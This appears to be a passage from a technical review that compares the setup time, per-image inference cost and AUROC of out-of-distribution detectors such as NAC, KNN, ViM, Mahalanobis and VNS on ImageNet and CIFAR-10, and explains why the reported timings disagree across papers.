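Liu and colleagues measured setup and inference for several detectors on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and one RTX 3090 graphics card. The inference figures are total times for the test run, averaged over five trials. GEN, one of the detectors they compared with NAC, computes an entropy-like score from the largest softmax probabilities and needs no training data.

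| Detector | Setup, seconds | Total inference, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.00 | 43.33 |
| SHE | 1,019.34 | 41.85 |
| ViM | 1,087.82 | 48.10 |
| NAC, layer4 | 5.43 | 39.63 |
| NAC, layer4 and layer3 | 6.75 | 46.09 |
| NAC, layer4 to layer2 | 7.75 | 69.73 |

NAC's setup is about 140 to 200 times faster than ViM's, mostly because NAC used only 1,000 training images, while ViM and SHE probably used all 1.28 million. If SHE did use all of them, it processed about 1,260 images per second during setup.

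ViM needs fewer images. Wang and colleagues estimated its subspace from 200,000, which would take less than three minutes to process at the same speed. NAC's advantage would also shrink on the ViT-B/16, where it used 50,000 images.

The linear algebra adds little to the setup time. Building a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix from every ImageNet feature takes about 5.4 trillion multiply-adds, equivalent to about 1,300 forward passes, while extracting the features takes 1.28 million forward passes. Since extraction takes most of the time, KNN's setup should take about as long as SHE's if KNN's bank uses all the images, and around ten seconds if it uses 1% of them.

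Setup times of 5 to 8 seconds are probably too short to include the search for NAC's settings. Each of the roughly 100 candidates per layer requires new histograms and new scores for the validation images. Storing the products of outputs and gradients would avoid repeating the backward passes, but the search could still take much longer than the final setup.

### Measured times per image

Sun and colleagues timed detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, without stating the hardware or the batch size. Liu and Qin timed them on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a Tesla T4 graphics card. Both report milliseconds per image, including the network's own forward pass:

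| Detector | ImageNet, Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.04 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 7.04 | 0.53 |
| fDBD | – | 0.53 |
| ViM | – | 0.70 |
| KNN, 1% bank | 7.04 | – |
| KNN, full bank | 10.31 | 1.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 | 2.83 |

On ImageNet, searching the full bank added 3.27 ms, or 46% of the network's time, roughly consistent with its 64% share of the operations. At this speed, KNN would be fast enough for a camera that takes 30 pictures per second, which leaves 33 ms for each, but Mahalanobis distance would be too slow.

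The Mahalanobis detector took far longer than the method requires. It added almost 29 ms, but its 6.2 million multiply-adds would take less than 0.01 ms at the speed of the KNN search. Calculating the distance class by class would explain some of the difference. The pixel changes in the original method would also add time if the test included them.

On CIFAR-10, KNN added 1.42 ms, nearly three times the network's own time, although the search adds only 5% to the number of operations. One possible reason is that the search ran on the CPU while the network ran on the GPU. Sun and colleagues' code uses an exact Faiss index, which runs on the CPU unless a developer moves it to the GPU.

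Liu and Qin's timings support their main claim about fDBD. Its shortcut formula added no measurable time, while finding the boundary distances by iterative optimisation took 992.2 ms per image. Their ImageNet table is less reliable for comparing detectors. It lists 6.81 ms for fDBD and 7.04 ms for MSP, even though fDBD needs the same forward pass plus extra work. The MSP time comes from Sun and colleagues' paper and the fDBD time from Liu and Qin's own run, so the difference is not evidence that fDBD is faster.

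Neither experiment timed NAC, but the CIFAR-10 test included ODIN, which uses a backward pass to change the pixels before it computes a softmax score. ODIN took 1.34 ms and MSP took 0.53 ms. The extra 0.81 ms covers a backward pass and probably a second forward pass. This fits the estimate that NAC with all four blocks would add somewhat less than the time of one forward pass.

### Why NAC appears faster than a detector that uses only logits

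NAC seems unlikely to need less computation than GEN. Both need the complete forward pass, but NAC then computes a gradient and looks up thousands of neuron states, while GEN only processes the class probabilities. Yet in Liu and colleagues' table, NAC with layer4 alone took 39.63 seconds and GEN took 43.33, which they present as evidence of NAC's efficiency.

The five trials varied by only about 0.3 seconds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A consistent difference in the software is more likely, such as how each detector loads images or moves results between processors. If such effects can offset the extra time NAC needs to compute its gradient, they could also account for much of its 8-second lead over ViM.

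The increase within NAC is more informative because the same method runs with more blocks. Adding layer3 took 6.5 seconds, and adding layer2 took another 23.6. If the forward pass accounted for all of the 39.63 seconds, the operation counts would predict increases of about 8 and 14 seconds. The measured increases follow a similar pattern but rise more steeply, perhaps because earlier blocks have larger feature maps, whose activations take longer to read and write. Liu and colleagues did not time NAC with all four blocks, the version with its best AUROC.

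### The 2026 timings and why the papers disagree

Pasarkar and Dieng timed five detectors for ImageNet classifiers on an NVIDIA A6000, using the fastest batch size for each. Their times in milliseconds per image also include the network:

| Backbone | GEN | NCI | VNS | AdaSCALE | RMDS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 2.50 | 64.66 |
| Swin-T | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 4.72 | 18.54 |
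| ViT-B/16 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.39 | 9.85 | 14.19 |

They conclude that RMDS++ can be over 80 times slower than VNS. That ratio applies to the code they ran. RMDS++ also uses one shared covariance, so the method needs far less computation than 64 ms suggests. Even the wasteful class-by-class calculation takes about as many operations as the ResNet-50, which ran in less than 0.6 ms.

Both transformers have 768 features and 1,000 classes, so RMDS++ does the same calculation for each, but it added about 17 ms on one and 12 ms on the other. VNS added 0.19 ms on the ResNet-50, a third of the network's time, though it increased the number of operations by only 0.005%. For small calculations like these, fixed overhead, such as the time taken to start each operation on the graphics card, evidently matters more than arithmetic.

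An ordinary forward pass through a ResNet-50 took 7.04 ms in Sun and colleagues' test and at most 0.59 ms in the newer test. A faster GPU and larger batches could both contribute to this twelvefold difference. The 3.27 ms that KNN added in Sun and colleagues' test is more than five times the network's time in the newer test, but the KNN search would also run faster there. The extra time measured in one paper therefore can't be meaningfully added to the times in another.

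Batch size has a particularly large effect on KNN. To score a single image, the processor has to read the whole 10.5 GB bank. At 600 GB per second, this takes 17.5 ms, however fast the arithmetic is. If 100 images arrive together, the processor can read the bank once for all of them, which cuts the reading time per image to 0.175 ms. The 2025 kernel PCA paper reports 16 ms for the search alone on ImageNet, about five times the time calculated from Sun and colleagues' figures. Differences in batch size and numerical precision could explain the gap.

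In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, KNN took 1.04 to 1.26 times as long as energy, and the overhead was larger for small, fast models. Searching only the stored features of the predicted class requires fewer comparisons but was slightly slower, taking 1.07 to 1.32 times as long as energy. This is probably because images in one batch then need different parts of the bank, so the processor can't handle them all in one large multiplication.

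### Smaller banks and approximate search

The simplest way to reduce the compute and memory KNN needs is to keep a random sample of the features. With 1% of ImageNet, the search takes about 26 million multiply-adds and 105 MB, and Sun and colleagues measured no added time. Sampling barely changed accuracy on this benchmark. The average AUROC was 84.59% with the sample and 84.37% with the full bank. With the contrastively trained network, it was 90.55% with the sample and 90.91% with the full bank.

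The same 1% reduction may not suit CIFAR-10, because Sun and colleagues reduce $k$ in proportion to the bank, which would take it from 50 to 0.5. A 10% sample would keep 5,000 features and allow $k = 5$, using 2.6 million multiply-adds per input and 10 MB of memory. Its AUROC would still need testing, because five neighbours give a noisier estimate than 50.

Another option is to replace groups of features with their centres. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) did this with k-means clustering on CIFAR-10. The full search had an AUROC of 92.52%, while one, three, five and ten centres gave 91.94%, 92.00%, 91.87% and 91.64%, so even a single centre lost less than a point. But this was anomaly detection, which treats one class as normal and flags departures from it, so the result may not hold for a ten-class classifier.

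*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces KNN's search with a reconstruction error. It maps the features through a non-linear function, finds their main directions of variation, and measures how much of a new input's mapped features these directions fail to reproduce. The computation per input doesn't grow with the size of the training set. The 2025 follow-up reports a time under 1 ms per input and memory use under 100 MiB on ImageNet.

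Pasarkar and Dieng got mixed results with kernel PCA, which both papers present as more accurate than KNN. It roughly matched KNN on CIFAR-10 (92.30% against 92.19%) but averaged only 69.04% over three ImageNet networks. They used the recommended default settings throughout, so better tuning might improve the ImageNet result.

Approximate search keeps the whole bank but compares each input with only part of it. One common method divides the stored features into cells around k-means centres and searches the cells nearest to the input. With 1,024 cells, each would hold about 1,250 ImageNet features. Searching eight cells would take roughly 11,000 comparisons, including those with the centres, instead of 1.28 million. The bank would still occupy 10.5 GB unless the developer also compressed the features.

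An approximate search can miss some of the nearest neighbours, which can make the $k$-th distance too large but never too small. The input then looks less familiar than it is. This lowers the AUROC only if it changes how ID and OOD inputs rank against each other. A threshold set with the same approximate search would already allow for a general increase in distances. Approximate search is harder to apply with the large $k$ used on ImageNet, because the searched cells have to contain most of the 1,000 nearest neighbours.

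Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, but they used exact search in their own experiments, so their AUROC figures don't measure how much accuracy approximate search would lose. Since a 1% sample is already fast and loses almost nothing on ImageNet, approximate search would be more useful where a small sample performs poorly.

### Cost and accuracy on CIFAR-10

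The next table lists each detector's operation count and its AUROC on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks. The AUROCs for fDBD, NCI and VNS are averages of Pasarkar and Dieng's results for the individual test sets.

| Detector | Added multiply-adds | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | almost none | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| Energy | almost none | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| fDBD | 522 | 90.58 | 93.16 |
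| NCI | 1,024 | 88.67 | 91.27 |
| VNS | 1,024 | 91.18 | 94.11 |
| RMDS | 4,698 | 89.80 | 92.20 |
| NAC, layer4 | 5,632 | – | 93.21 |
| ViM | 0.13 million | 88.68 | 93.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 million | 84.20 | 89.72 |
| KNN, full bank | 25.6 million | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| NAC, layer4 and layer3 | 0.13 billion | – | 94.35 |
| NAC, all four blocks | 0.40 billion | 90.88 | 94.60 |

VNS takes less compute per input than KNN, ViM, RMDS and Mahalanobis distance, and it detects both near-OOD and far-OOD images more accurately. Mahalanobis distance does worse even than MSP. fDBD is more accurate than NCI and takes less compute. It is about as accurate as KNN, with about 49,000 times fewer operations.

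NAC with all four blocks is the only computationally heavy detector that keeps an advantage. It leads VNS by 0.49 points on far-OOD images but trails it by 0.30 on near-OOD images. Both gaps are about as large as NAC's variation between trained networks. Using only layer4 and layer3 lowers far-OOD AUROC by 0.25 points but avoids two thirds of the added computation, so the other two blocks are worth including only if even small gains matter.

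VNS still leads on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where its far-OOD average is 96.07%, 0.78 points above NAC's and further above ViM's and KNN's. With the ViT-B/16, however, VNS averages 92.73%, slightly below ViM and NAC. ViM adds very little computation compared with the network's own, so it remains a reasonable choice for far-OOD images on that backbone.
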